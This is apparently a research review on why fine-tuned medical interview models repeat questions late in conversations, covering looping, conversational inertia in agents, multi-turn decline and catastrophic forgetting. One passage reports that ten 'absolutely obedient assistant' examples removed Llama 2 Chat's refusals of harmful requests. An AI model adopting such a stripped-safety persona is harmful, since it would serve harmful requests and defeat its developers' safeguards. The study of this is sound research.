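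Raising the temperature broke up the loops but didn't help the model learn the route. When the training walks included some wrong turns, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, against 24.6 for a perfect learner. Choosing exactly the right step matters less in an interview than on a map, because many different questions can be useful at the same point. If a template is more probable than any alternative only by the small margin in the table, sampling at temperature 1 should replace most repeats with new questions, many of them worth asking.

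Evidence from full-size models is less direct. Pipis and colleagues counted a response as looping if it contained the same long string at least 20 times. On problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses with greedy decoding. QwQ-32B, the larger teacher model whose worked solutions it was trained on, looped in 4%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more often, so the gap suggests errors in learning. The student also looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest.

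In one case, the researchers cut off the student's working just before its final loop and had both models continue from there 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. The teacher produced a key insight in 34 continuations, and the student in one. This result fits the proposition, but it comes from a single problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models are an exception to the pattern with difficulty. They looped more on easy problems, often because they found the answer and then kept announcing that they were about to present it.

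In the controlled experiment, larger networks also looped less on the maps with short branches. Under greedy decoding, a 12-layer network never looped, a 2-layer network returned to the start about 10 times per map, and a 1-layer network did so about 53 times. Lim and colleagues found smaller drops in larger models, which would fit this result but may be noise.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports a closer counterpart to a repeated interview question. It measures how often failed chains of reasoning return to a starting point that the model has already rejected. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share was 83% with greedy decoding and 48% with random sampling. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 52% and 38%. A model can return to a rejected idea in different words, and random sampling evidently leaves much of this kind of repetition in place.

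Reinforcement learning can similarly lead a model to settle for an easy option. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on mazes with a goal that was hard to reach and a safe square that was easy to reach. The network earned 1 point for reaching the goal, 0.4 for the safe square and 0 for failing. Under two standard training methods, it soon went to the safe square every time. As a network becomes nearly certain to make one choice, the training signal that could correct it shrinks toward zero. The mazes differ from fine-tuning on interviews because they gave the safe option its own reward. Fine-tuning gives a stale question no more credit for its format than any other well-formed question.

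The proposition is difficult to apply to interviews. The template must already have some probability at turn 10, and Pipis and colleagues say that extensive looping is less likely when the repetitive action is rare in the training data. Doctors presumably almost never ask about onset a second time. To produce the turn-10 question, the model would also have to fail to distinguish late turns from early ones, where asking about onset is common.

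A rough estimate of rebalancing's effect assumes that every doctor asks about onset once per interview and that the model ignores the conversation completely. Interviews average six turns in the skewed training data and eight in the uniform data, so the question would have a probability of about 1/6 after skewed training and 1/8 after uniform training. Greedy decoding would choose it if the remaining probability were split equally among more than five alternatives in the first case, or more than seven in the second. Doctors surely have more than seven other things to ask, so the model would produce the template either way. If this explanation is right, rebalancing must help mainly by teaching the model to tell late turns from early ones, and hardly at all by making the template rarer.

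The training data can also affect whether a model repeats itself. In another map experiment, Pipis and colleagues trained a model on walks that picked a branch at random and returned to the start after each wrong one. The model learned nearly even probabilities for the branches, but its small errors persisted. It rated the same branch most likely on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, so under greedy decoding it kept going back down the same one or two branches and reached the goal only 44% of the time. They then made the training walks slightly less likely to take a branch already tried. The model trained on these walks never repeated a branch and always reached the goal.

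They also describe how a model can come to favour repeating a mistake. The map had ten branches, and the training walks took the right one half the time and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. Once the model has tried a wrong branch, it can recognise that branch and give it 0.125. If it can't tell the other nine apart, they share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so the known mistake becomes the most likely choice. This is the researchers' interpretation of why their model looped, and they didn't test it separately.

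Interviews should resemble the version that discourages repeats, because doctors move on once they have an answer. A model learns this even from four-turn interviews. For format inertia to arise this way, the model would have to learn not to repeat itself over a few turns but fail to apply that by turn 10, and neither the proposition nor the map experiments explain why that would happen.

One repeat can make the next more likely. When Pipis and colleagues made 0.1% of the training walks pure loops, the model behaved normally at first, but the probability of jumping back approached 1 the longer it looped. A similar effect could explain the identical questions at turns 11 and 12.

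### From repetition to invention

Models often make something up when they don't know an answer, which leaves open why an interview model would repeat itself instead. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) compared the two behaviours directly in *From Loops to Oops*. They wrote 95 questions, each with at most 15 correct, well-known answers (such as the colours of the Olympic rings), and asked models for 25 answers to each. Once a model runs out of correct answers, it must repeat itself, make something up, stop or change the subject.

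Small models in the Pythia family mostly repeated themselves. Larger ones repeated themselves less and gave more correct answers, but also more invented ones. Longer pretraining had the same effect, as did instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) in most cases. When asked about people who didn't exist, models with under a billion parameters invented about 15% of their answers, while larger ones invented more than 30%.

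Within a single list, the order was reversed. Models usually gave correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeats. In biographies of obscure people, they also first reworded facts they had already given, then repeated them exactly. Ivgi and colleagues therefore place reworded repetition between exact repetition and invention. But they counted exact repeats and inventions item by item and tracked rewording only through the share of distinct tokens in a text, so the place of rewording in the ranking of weaker and stronger models is less certain than that of the other two.

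The interview task puts a model under similar pressure. Lim and colleagues' prompt provides no way to end the interview, so a model with nothing useful left to ask must still ask something. In Ivgi and colleagues' experiment, removing the demand for 25 answers reduced this pressure but didn't eliminate the fallbacks. Larger Pythia models still repeated less and invented more than smaller ones. Telling instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of made nearly all of them invent more.

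A second, differently worded question about onset is reworded repetition, and the identical questions at turns 11 and 12 are exact repetition. Invention has no exact equivalent, because a question about symptoms doesn't assert a fact that could be false. The closest is a question on a new subject that is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Lim and colleagues score such a question the same as a repeat, so their content score can't show where on the scale a model's failures fall.

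The order of repetition within a long output fits their examples fairly well. Turn 10 reuses the pattern of turn 2, and only later does a question come back word for word. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports the same order in reasoning models, which consistently repeated ideas before they repeated exact text. So a reworded question could be an early stage of a process that ends in exact repetition.

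The ranking by strength fits Lim and colleagues' results less well. Their models had already been instruction-tuned, and the largest had 27 billion parameters, so they should tend toward irrelevant new questions more than toward repeats. Further fine-tuning on interviews should, if anything, have strengthened that tendency, but it made the questions more repetitive. Conversation length can't explain the increase, because the starting model's questions showed no such trend. The ranking may describe what repetition looks like as it develops, but it doesn't explain why skewed fine-tuning causes it.

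Ivgi and colleagues also studied only facts recalled from memory and left the use of information in the prompt to future work. At turn 10 of the headache interview, the patient's answer is already in the prompt, and the model has to identify which subject is still open.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

Lim and colleagues' wording suggests two sources for the template. They write of "previously generated question patterns", which are part of the conversation, and of "safe, repetitive question templates", which could come from the training data. Their similarity measure can't distinguish between these sources, because a stock question from training that the model uses twice looks the same as a question copied from turn 4.

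Editing the conversation would show whether the model is copying an earlier question or using a template learned in training. Researchers could remove the early question about onset and put the patient's answer in the opening summary instead. If the model still asked about onset at turn 10, it couldn't be copying an earlier question. They could also plant a question that is rare in the training data, such as whether the patient keeps birds, at turn 3. If variations of it came back at turn 10, the model would be getting them from the conversation. A template learned in training should also appear late in interviews with many different patients, while a copied question should vary with what the model asked earlier.

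Researchers could test the blind guess more directly with an experiment modelled on the "I don't know" one. In some training examples from late turns, they could replace the doctor's question with one distinctive but harmless question. A control model would see that question equally often, but at random turns. If a model learns its blind guess from late turns, the first model should ask mostly the distinctive question late in its interviews, and the control should not.

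The model's probabilities at turn 10 would show whether a hard choice causes the repeats. If the template is the most likely question at only 10% and dozens of others share the rest, the situation matches Proposition 3.1, and a higher temperature should sharply reduce the repeats. If the template has 90%, confusion among the alternatives can't be the main cause, because something must have raised the probability of the template itself. To measure this properly, researchers would have to add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same question, since a model may divide its probability among several ways of asking about onset.

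Researchers could test Ivgi and colleagues' scale on interviews like those Lim and colleagues already ran by sorting the failed questions from the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-3 into exact repeats, reworded repeats and irrelevant new questions. If the scale applies to interviews, repeats should make up a smaller share of the larger models' failures, even where the models' content scores are almost the same.

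## Do models do this without being fine-tuned?

Models can repeat themselves in long conversations without being fine-tuned for the task. Agents in text games copy their own earlier moves, and chat models stick to answers that later messages have made wrong. However, Lim and colleagues' starting models did not grow more repetitive when they interviewed the same patients as the fine-tuned models. In those interviews, skewed fine-tuning may have created the problem or strengthened a tendency that was too weak to notice before.

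### Agents that copy their own moves

The most detailed study of the general tendency is *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, by Yang Wan, Zheng Cao and colleagues. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini as agents, which read an observation, reply with a thought and an action, and then read what happened. The eight environments included a maze, a simulated web shop, Hangman, and a household in which the agent has to find and move objects. Each episode had a limit of between 40 and 120 steps.

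One household run comes close to format inertia. After an unexpected result, the agent repeated the action "exit" until the program removed most of its history. In TextCraft, a crafting game, Qwen3-8B repeated its previous action on 28% of steps and Llama3.1-8B on 6%. In the maze, the figures were 22% and 17%, but some of those repeats were surely correct, since walking down a corridor takes several identical moves.

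Wan and colleagues attribute the repetition to conversational inertia, in which a model treats its own earlier turns as examples to follow. They looked for signs of this in the models' attention, the step in which a model assigns a weight to every earlier token before producing the next one. The weights add up to 1, and tokens with larger weights have more influence on what comes next.

To measure it, the researchers took the weights from the model's final layer and averaged them over that layer's attention heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism. They sorted the earlier text into the system instructions, the user's messages (here, the observations) and the model's previous replies, and added up the weight on each. For conversational inertia, they counted only the weight on matching positions. When the model writes the 12th token of a reply, the measure covers roughly the 7th to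 the 17th token of each earlier reply:

D = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ Σⱼ a(i, k, j), over positions with |i − j| ≤ 5,

where n is the number of tokens in the new reply and a(i, k, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j of earlier reply k. These positions form diagonal lines on a plot of the weights, so the paper calls the measure diagonal attention.

As conversations grew longer, the weight on the model's earlier replies rose steadily, the weight on the user's messages stayed about level, and the weight on the system instructions fell. Every turn adds an observation as well as a reply, so the growing amount of text doesn't by itself explain why only the weight on the replies rose.

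In Qwen3-8B, diagonal attention averaged 2.05% of all attention and 23% of the attention to earlier replies. Whether 23% is a lot depends on how long the replies are. A band of 11 tokens covers 22% of a 50-token reply, so attention spread evenly over such replies would give nearly the same figure. The paper's attention plots are better evidence because they show distinct diagonal lines, which evenly spread attention would not produce.

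### Does a shorter history help?

If agents imitate their own history, removing some of it should help. Wan and colleagues compared four ways of managing it:

- Full history keeps everything, up to a limit that differs by environment.
- A recent window keeps only the last six turns.
- Clearing lets the history build up and, each time it would reach 12 turns, cuts it back to the latest one.
- Summarising clears the history in the same way but adds a summary written by a model of the same size.

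The table gives the average scores over the eight environments. It also includes two models after preference training, which is explained below.

| Model | Full history | Recent window | Clearing | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, preference-trained | 59.0 | 67.4 | 72.5 | 70.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, preference-trained | 47.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
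| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

Full history gave the lowest average for every model. Clearing beat the recent window even though both show the model six earlier turns on average, so length doesn't fully explain the difference. Wan and colleagues attribute it to the recent window always containing the latest moves, which can keep a loop going, while clearing leaves almost nothing to copy. Clearing's advantage was 4 to 5 points for Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini but only 0.6 for Llama3.1-8B.

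Wan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 for these runs, partly because an agent at temperature zero can get stuck in a loop, which would have made the full-history results look worse. A long history therefore hurt the results even with a good deal of randomness.

Old turns also contain information that some tasks need. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 in the household environment with its full history and 54.5 with clearing, and it also did better with the full history in the web shop environment. In a medical interview, clearing would delete both the model's question about onset and the patient's answer, so the model might well ask again.

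Preference training tries to reduce the imitation while leaving the history in place. At each step, the researchers had the model choose one action after seeing a long history and another after seeing only the last six turns. Where the two differed, they trained the model to prefer the second, on the assumption that it contained less imitation. The method needs no information about which action was better. For each pair, training reduces

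L = −log σ( β log [p(a_short) / p₀(a_short)] − β log [p(a_long) / p₀(a_long)] ),

where p is the probability the model now gives an action after the short history, p₀ is the probability it gave before training, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant, set here to 0.01. The loss falls as the short-history action gains probability relative to the long-history one.

With 1,000 pairs from each environment, this raised Qwen3-8B's score with clearing from 68.9 to 72.5 and cut its diagonal attention by 11% or more. Its scores on two general knowledge tests hardly changed. Llama3.1-8B gained almost nothing. Wan and colleagues attribute this to its weaker inertia, since it had less diagonal attention and repeated fewer actions to begin with. But Llama3.1-8B scored about 10 points lower with a full history than with the recent window, the same drop as Qwen3-8B. Something other than inertia,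 at least as they measure it, must account for part of Llama3.1-8B's drop.

The attention evidence is correlational, and Wan and colleagues say they don't claim to have proved that diagonal attention causes the poor performance. The idea is plausible because these models contain known circuits for copying. But clearing changes the length of the model's input and the information in it, as well as its attention, and preference training changes the model's weights, so neither isolates the effect of attention.

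An experiment in the maze gives more direct evidence that the content of the history matters. The researchers started every run from the same position and wrote the first four moves themselves. One version headed efficiently toward the goal, and the other went right, left, right, left. Agents did much worse after the pointless opening, scoring 3.1 with a six-turn window and 32.8 with clearing. The score with the window was low even though the opening moves dropped out of view within a few steps, presumably because the agent's own imitations had replaced them by then.

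### The wider decline in long conversations

Chat models also do worse when a task takes several turns, and much of that decline is unrelated to repeated questions. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) takes 600 instructions from existing tests and splits each into pieces. In one instruction, Jay wants 60 snowballs, can make 20 an hour and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. The model sees all of this at once in the single-turn version, while in the multi-turn version a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one further fact per turn.

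Across 15 models and six tasks, performance dropped by an average of 39%. The rewording wasn't to blame, because models given all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original performance. Most of the drop came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and calculated, for each instruction,

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

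A model that solves a problem in six runs out of ten has an average score of 60, an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. Splitting the instruction across several turns lowered aptitude by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%. With the temperature set to zero for both the model and the simulated user, GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 points, compared with 3 when it received the whole instruction at once. Laban and Hayashi suggest that a single different token in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

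They found several behaviours that could explain the decline. In one, which resembles inertia, models often answered before they had enough information and then built on that answer. In the coding and maths tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when their first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Programs also got longer with each attempt. Even the correct ones were 27% longer than correct programs from single-turn conversations, as if the model had kept material from its failed attempts.

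Two later papers support the idea that a model's own replies cause some of the drop in performance. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) repeated the maths task but removed the model's earlier replies from the conversation. Performance partly recovered, and in the cases that improved, the model's earlier responses had often distracted or confused it. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* traced most multi-turn failures to earlier responses, which either passed on an error or misled the model in some other way.

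Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame the communication between user and model instead. They argue that people leave things out and the model fills the gaps with what an average user would probably want. On four of the six tasks, they report that GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% with full instructions and 48.5% when the instructions came in pieces. (The four task scores behind the 92.7% figure actually average 91.1%.) They then added a mediator, a second model that rewrote the conversation as one complete request before the first model answered. This recovered 20 to 24 points in each of the three models they tested. For GPT-4o-mini, a memory system that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation recovered only 3 points, so Liu and colleagues conclude that forgetting isn't the main problem.

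The improvement with the mediator could come from clearer intent, from the absence of the model's earlier replies, or from both, because the answering model receives only the rewritten request. The mediator's instructions even include a rule to ignore what the AI said.

Liu and colleagues also argue that no larger model could recover the necessary information because it is absent from the conversation. This seems to conflict with Laban and Hayashi's list experiment, in which the same pieces were enough for nearly full performance. As further support, Liu and colleagues state that models of every size lose about 60% of their performance, but in Laban and Hayashi's results, models kept roughly 60%.

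Misread intent is a poor explanation for a repeated interview question, because the patient picks an answer from a short list that the model wrote, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Premature answers don't explain it either, since an interviewing model isn't trying to solve anything yet. Reliance on earlier output is the only part of this research that applies easily to interviews.

The timing also differs. When Laban and Hayashi split some instructions into two to eight pieces, both models they tested became less reliable with just two pieces, and splitting the instructions further made little difference. In Lim and colleagues' fine-tuned models, by contrast, repetition built up over the interview.

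### Medical conversations

Medical tests of models without special interview training show both an early drop and a late stall. In Munnangi and Savage's test, where the patient asks the questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. Most of the drop came at the first follow-up, and the scores then levelled off. A Llama model got worse at every turn. Neither pattern is much evidence about repetition, because the patient's new questions move the conversation forward whatever the model does.

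Mohamed and colleagues' simulated consultations are closer to pre-consultation because the model has to choose the questions. The 15 models lost between 13 and 39 percentage points in diagnostic accuracy when they had to interview the patient instead of reading the complete record. The best of them, Kimi-K2.5, fell from 72% to 42%. Some loss is unavoidable, since a model can't use a fact it never asked about. But on 60 difficult cases, resident doctors using the same simulated patients were right 48% of the time after an average of 7 turns, while five of the models averaged 27% after 12.

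Mohamed and colleagues found that once accuracy had levelled off, usually after 6 to 12 turns, extra turns mostly brought more low-value questions. For almost every model, an automated judge rated between 90% and 99% of the questions relevant. A second question about when a headache began is still relevant to the headache, so this measure, like the format score, can stay high while the interview yields no new information.

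Clinicians reviewed 100 consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis and found repetitive, circular or uninformative turns in 57 of them, more than any other problem. This is much higher than the rate of unnecessary repeats in TeleMedBench, but the clinicians used a broader category, looked only at failures and reviewed older models.

So models do stall in long interviews even without training on a corpus of short ones. We can't judge from the 57% how much repetition matters, because the paper gives no matching figure for the successful consultations. A few of the 15 models had medical fine-tuning. One of these, HuatuoGPT, was the only model that benefited much from longer interviews, so medical fine-tuning doesn't always make a model stall sooner.

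### Is format inertia just context rot?

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as their input got longer, even on simple tasks. Lim and colleagues treat format inertia as a different problem, mainly because the format holds up while the content fails. They add that format inertia has a recognisable pattern, which makes it easier to fix, and that it is especially frustrating for patients.

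Their scores don't directly test the main argument. The format and content scores are averages over whole interviews, and the fall in content is the difference between a model's scores before and after fine-tuning, whereas context rot is a change within one conversation. Separating the effect of fine-tuning from context rot would require both scores at each turn, but Lim and colleagues' turn-by-turn graph covers only content.

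The model probably did keep following the format, though. After training on the skewed 1,000 set, Gemma-3 4B broke a format rule on only 4.0% of turns. Even if every interview ran to 12 turns and all the violations fell in the last three, the model would have followed every rule on 84% of those late turns.

A perfect format late in the interview wouldn't rule out a general decline. Following fixed rules is much easier than finding a useful new question, so a decline in every ability could show up first in the content and leave the format looking untouched. Conversational inertia should also produce good format with stale content, and more directly, because a model that copies its earlier replies copies their layout as well.

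A better argument is that the starting model's questions didn't become more alike over the interview. They should have if long input alone caused the repetition. The input also wasn't very long. A dozen short questions with their options and answers probably come to one or two thousand tokens, whereas Chroma illustrates the problem by comparing how a model handles the 100th token with how it handles the 10,000th.

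Conversational inertia is harder to rule out on grounds of length, because a 12-turn interview should be long enough for it to appear if the starting model was prone to it. In Wan and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 64.9 with the last 6 turns in view to 60.7 with the last 11.

The tendency could still be common elsewhere despite a flat result for one starting model on one task, because models differ in how often they repeat themselves. In TextCraft, Qwen3-8B repeated its last action more than four times as often as Llama3.1-8B, and Lim and colleagues used neither model. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that the size of the wider decline in multi-turn performance depended on the combination of model and task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering and found at least one that kept nearly all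 of its single-turn performance.

The flat result may have another cause. Before fine-tuning, the small models broke the format rules on most turns, so their earlier replies were probably less uniform. Fine-tuning made nearly every reply follow the same layout, with the question and the options in the same places. If models copy from matching positions in their earlier replies, a rigid layout gives them more to copy, so learning the format would itself strengthen the inertia, whatever the mix of interview lengths.

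That can't be the full explanation, because training on the uniform set produced equally regular output and better questions. Either the longer interviews taught the model to copy less, or they improved its questions in some other way. The missing similarity curve for the uniform set would help. If it showed that questions also became more alike over the interview, but more slowly, the format would be contributing to the repetition and the skewed data would be making it worse.

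In Lim and colleagues' experiment, each of the three versions of the model wrote its own questions, so by turn 10 they had different histories to copy from. Giving all three the same first nine turns would separate the effect of the training from the effect of the transcript. If the skewed model still repeated itself more than the starting model, fine-tuning must have changed how it responds to a conversation. If the starting model repeated itself just as often after nine neatly formatted questions, it already had the tendency, and fine-tuning only supplied the pattern to copy.

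## Has the model forgotten a skill it had?

In a broad sense, it has. Before fine-tuning, the models that Lim and colleagues tested asked useful questions more often, and their questions didn't become more alike over an interview, so training on skewed data made them worse in both respects. But forgetting usually means getting worse at tasks other than the one being trained, and these models got worse at the task they were trained on. It is also unknown whether training erased the skill or left it in place but inaccessible. In other models with similar losses, the skill has often still been there.

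### How researchers measure forgetting

To measure catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one thing costs a model an earlier ability, researchers test the model on an old task, train it on a new one and repeat the test. For a model that learns T tasks in a row, *Beyond Static Models* (2026) gives a standard formula:

forgetting rate = 1/(T − 1) × Σ (best earlier score on task i − final score on task i), summed over every task except the last.

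With two tasks, this is simply the old task's score before the new training minus its score afterwards.

An average score can hide losses. If training makes a model fail ten questions it used to answer correctly and pass ten others it used to fail, its accuracy stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore compares answers question by question. When further training turned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 into a coding model, the accuracy scores suggested little forgetting, but the question-by-question comparison showed a moderate amount. The content score in the medical study is also an average, so a model could have improved early in its interviews and lost more at the end than the overall drop suggests.

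The usual explanation for forgetting is interference. A network doesn't keep each ability in a separate place, so many abilities depend on the same weights. According to *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), updates that fit new data can overwrite weights that are crucial for earlier tasks. For one small training step of size η, the effect on the old task is roughly

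change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new),

where g_old and g_new are the gradients, the directions in which the loss on each task rises fastest. If the gradients point in similar directions, learning the new task also helps with the old one. If they point in opposite directions, each step makes the old task worse, and nothing in the new data corrects this.

Some of this damage is permanent. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that models near their storage capacity can't absorb new information without overwriting old knowledge. Models with spare capacity forgot almost nothing if training also kept their predictions on self-generated text close to the original ones. A thousand interviews contain little new information, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely cause of format inertia, but it can't be ruled out for a small model trained on an enormous amount of text,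 which may have little capacity left.

### Facts that survive a failed test

A model can fail a test on something it still knows. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, called this spurious forgetting. In one of their examples, Llama 2 7B Chat initially resisted every harmful request in a standard safety test. After training on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant, it resisted none. After training on ten more, which paired harmful requests with the original model's refusals, it resisted about 99%. Safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples, so it seems implausible that ten could erase its effects and another ten rebuild them.

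For a stricter test, Zheng and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthday, a university and an employer, so that the model couldn't have learned these facts anywhere else. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people and then taught it to answer questions about them, which was the old task. The new task was to answer questions about 20,000 people the model had never seen. Within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps on the new task, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

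The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in the training, trained each copy on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. The training half didn't contain the answers to the test half, so a model that had lost those facts would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of the new task still scored 96%, so the model had retained nearly all the facts.

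Zheng and colleagues concluded that the model had lost "task alignment", meaning the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of task. At the start of training on the new task, the gradients for the old and new tasks pointed in opposite directions, and the first 150 steps mostly undid the changes that had enabled the model to answer the old questions.

The shift in the model's internal representations began in its lower layers, which process the input first, and built up from there. Freezing those layers during the new task raised the final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and the model still learned more than 99% of the new answers. The best result among other methods that stored no old data was about 23% at that level of new learning. Mixing old questions into the new training worked better, with accuracy on the old questions reaching 77% with a fifth of the old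 data and 81% with half.

Freezing layers can also hinder learning. When the researchers edited facts in Llama 3 8B over ten rounds, freezing the lowest layer after the first round raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, but freezing the lowest six layers throughout reduced it to 51%.

### A collapse that partly reverses itself

In those experiments, the old facts came back after practice on old questions or similar examples. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* that old facts can also return while a model trains only on new ones.

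Researchers trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people. For each attribute, they split the possible answers in half and gave one half to each group, so the groups never shared a birthplace or an employer. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's half.

Recall of the first group's facts collapsed well before the model had learned the new ones. It partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though the first group never reappeared in training, and then declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly and steadily in both groups, without a collapse.

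The explanation starts from the scores that the model gives to candidate answers. New training changes these scores, and for each old fact the change has two parts:

current score = original score + common shift + individual change.

The common shift is the average change across the first group's facts about one attribute, such as birthplace. The individual change is the rest of the change for a particular fact. At first, the model mainly learns what the new examples have in common, which is that their answers lie in the second half. Questions about old and new people look alike, so the common shift raises the scores of the second half's answers for both groups.

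Suppose the correct answer for an old person is Boston, with a score of 8. Lima, from the same half of the answers, has 5, and Oslo, from the other half, has 4. If the shift adds 6 to every answer in Oslo's half, Oslo ranks first with 10. The model now gives the wrong answer, but Boston still ranks above Lima, and subtracting the shift makes Boston the top answer again.

When Palit and colleagues did this subtraction in the trained transformer, the collapse disappeared. The model recalled the old facts almost perfectly, apart from the slow decline caused by the changes specific to each fact. The model had therefore lost access to the facts in the collapse, while the slow decline had damaged the facts themselves.

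The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales the model's internal signals to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, a large common shift weakens the signals that carry the details of each fact. This helps at first, because the model's specific guesses about the new people are wrong. Once the model has learned their facts, the shift weakens those too, so training shrinks it and the old facts become readable again. In a simplified version of the network without normalisation, the old facts never came back.

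The researchers also tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on 422 facts it already knew. Training it on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities produced the same collapse and recovery, but training it on real products and their manufacturers produced a decline with no recovery. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product is a clue to its manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training never undoes it.

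Editing the weights restored most of the old facts in both cases. The researchers removed only the largest component, a single direction, from the total change that training had made to each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. One direction per matrix is too small to contain hundreds of separate answers, so the answers must have survived in the rest of the weights. However, this was the only pretrained model in the study, and the two kinds of new facts differed in more than one way.

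The same process could plausibly occur in interview training. Early turns dominate the skewed sets, so a common shift would raise the scores of typical early questions at every turn, including turn 10, where they are often stale. The shift would still help on nearly all the training examples, so nothing in training would reverse it, much as with the real products. That would explain why eight times as much skewed data didn't help. But a model can distinguish turn 10 from turn 2 using the conversation so far, and nobody has looked for such a shift in an interview model.

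### Does format inertia count as forgetting?

In the standard definition of forgetting, training on a new task makes a model worse at an old one. In the medical study, the models got worse at interviewing, the same task they were trained on, although their format skill improved greatly. The training data included late questions, but not many. This looks more like a failure to learn the rare part of a task than like forgetting. Lim and colleagues also describe it this way, blaming limited exposure to long dialogues.

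Limited exposure to late turns can't be the whole explanation. The starting model had no exposure to this corpus, and its questions didn't become more repetitive. If fine-tuning had only taught the model too little about late turns, the model should have stayed about as good at them as before. It got worse, so the training must have removed or hidden some of that ability.

The closest parallel is in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), which showed that a model can lose part of a skill while training on that same skill. In one of the tasks, a model has to combine the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training. The researchers also tested the model on an unfamiliar version in which they counted as 11, 12 and 13.

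The Llama model had learned the output format by checkpoint 50, and its accuracy on the unfamiliar version peaked at checkpoint 140. From then until training ended at checkpoint 1,100, it kept getting better at the familiar version, which it was trained on, and worse at the unfamiliar one, so results on the training task alone would not have shown the decline.

Reinforcement learning afterwards recovered part of the loss, but only when it started from a middle stretch of the training, and it rarely took the model past its earlier peak. Jin and colleagues attribute the recovery partly to the fact that many hands of cards have several correct solutions. Reinforcement learning rewards all of them, while supervised fine-tuning penalises any that differ from the one in the training data. Medical interviews should have the same problem, since there are usually several good questions to ask next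 and the training data contain only the one the doctor chose.

The parallel is limited because the unfamiliar card game used a rule that never appeared in training, whereas long interviews were rare but present. The card model also gained some of the ability during fine-tuning before losing it. Lim and colleagues published scores only for the start and end of training, so it is unclear whether their models' questions also improved before getting worse. Scoring a few copies of the models saved partway through training would settle this.

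Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds without doing much to what it knows. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three models on short factual answers in two subject areas. The models' typical response to general instructions shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter to a friend in lowercase, one model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital. Scores on four tests that required written answers fell by an average of 35 points. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by only 0.4 points. The researchers scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the models didn't have to write anything.

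Those models kept using the style of their training examples in situations that called for something else. A stale interview question may be a similar case, in which the model carries habits from early turns into late ones. However, Shi and colleagues saw instruction-following collapse because their tests demanded formats unlike the training data, whereas the interview models faced exactly the format they were trained on.

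Some forgetting probably did take place, but "catastrophic forgetting" is a poor name for format inertia. The loss was small compared with the 90-point drop in the biography experiment, and part of it may come from having to obey the format rules. Forgetting also doesn't explain why repeats replaced the lost questions. That requires another cause, such as a learned fallback or a tendency to copy earlier turns.

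The results with the uniform training set show that a model can be fine-tuned on this task without losing its interviewing skill. But those training runs all began from the starting model, not from one that skewed data had already damaged, so they can't show whether the damage was reversible or whether the damaged model still had the skill.

### Is the skill erased or hidden?

Three fairly simple tests could help answer this. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published results from running them on format inertia, and Lim and colleagues report no recovery experiments.

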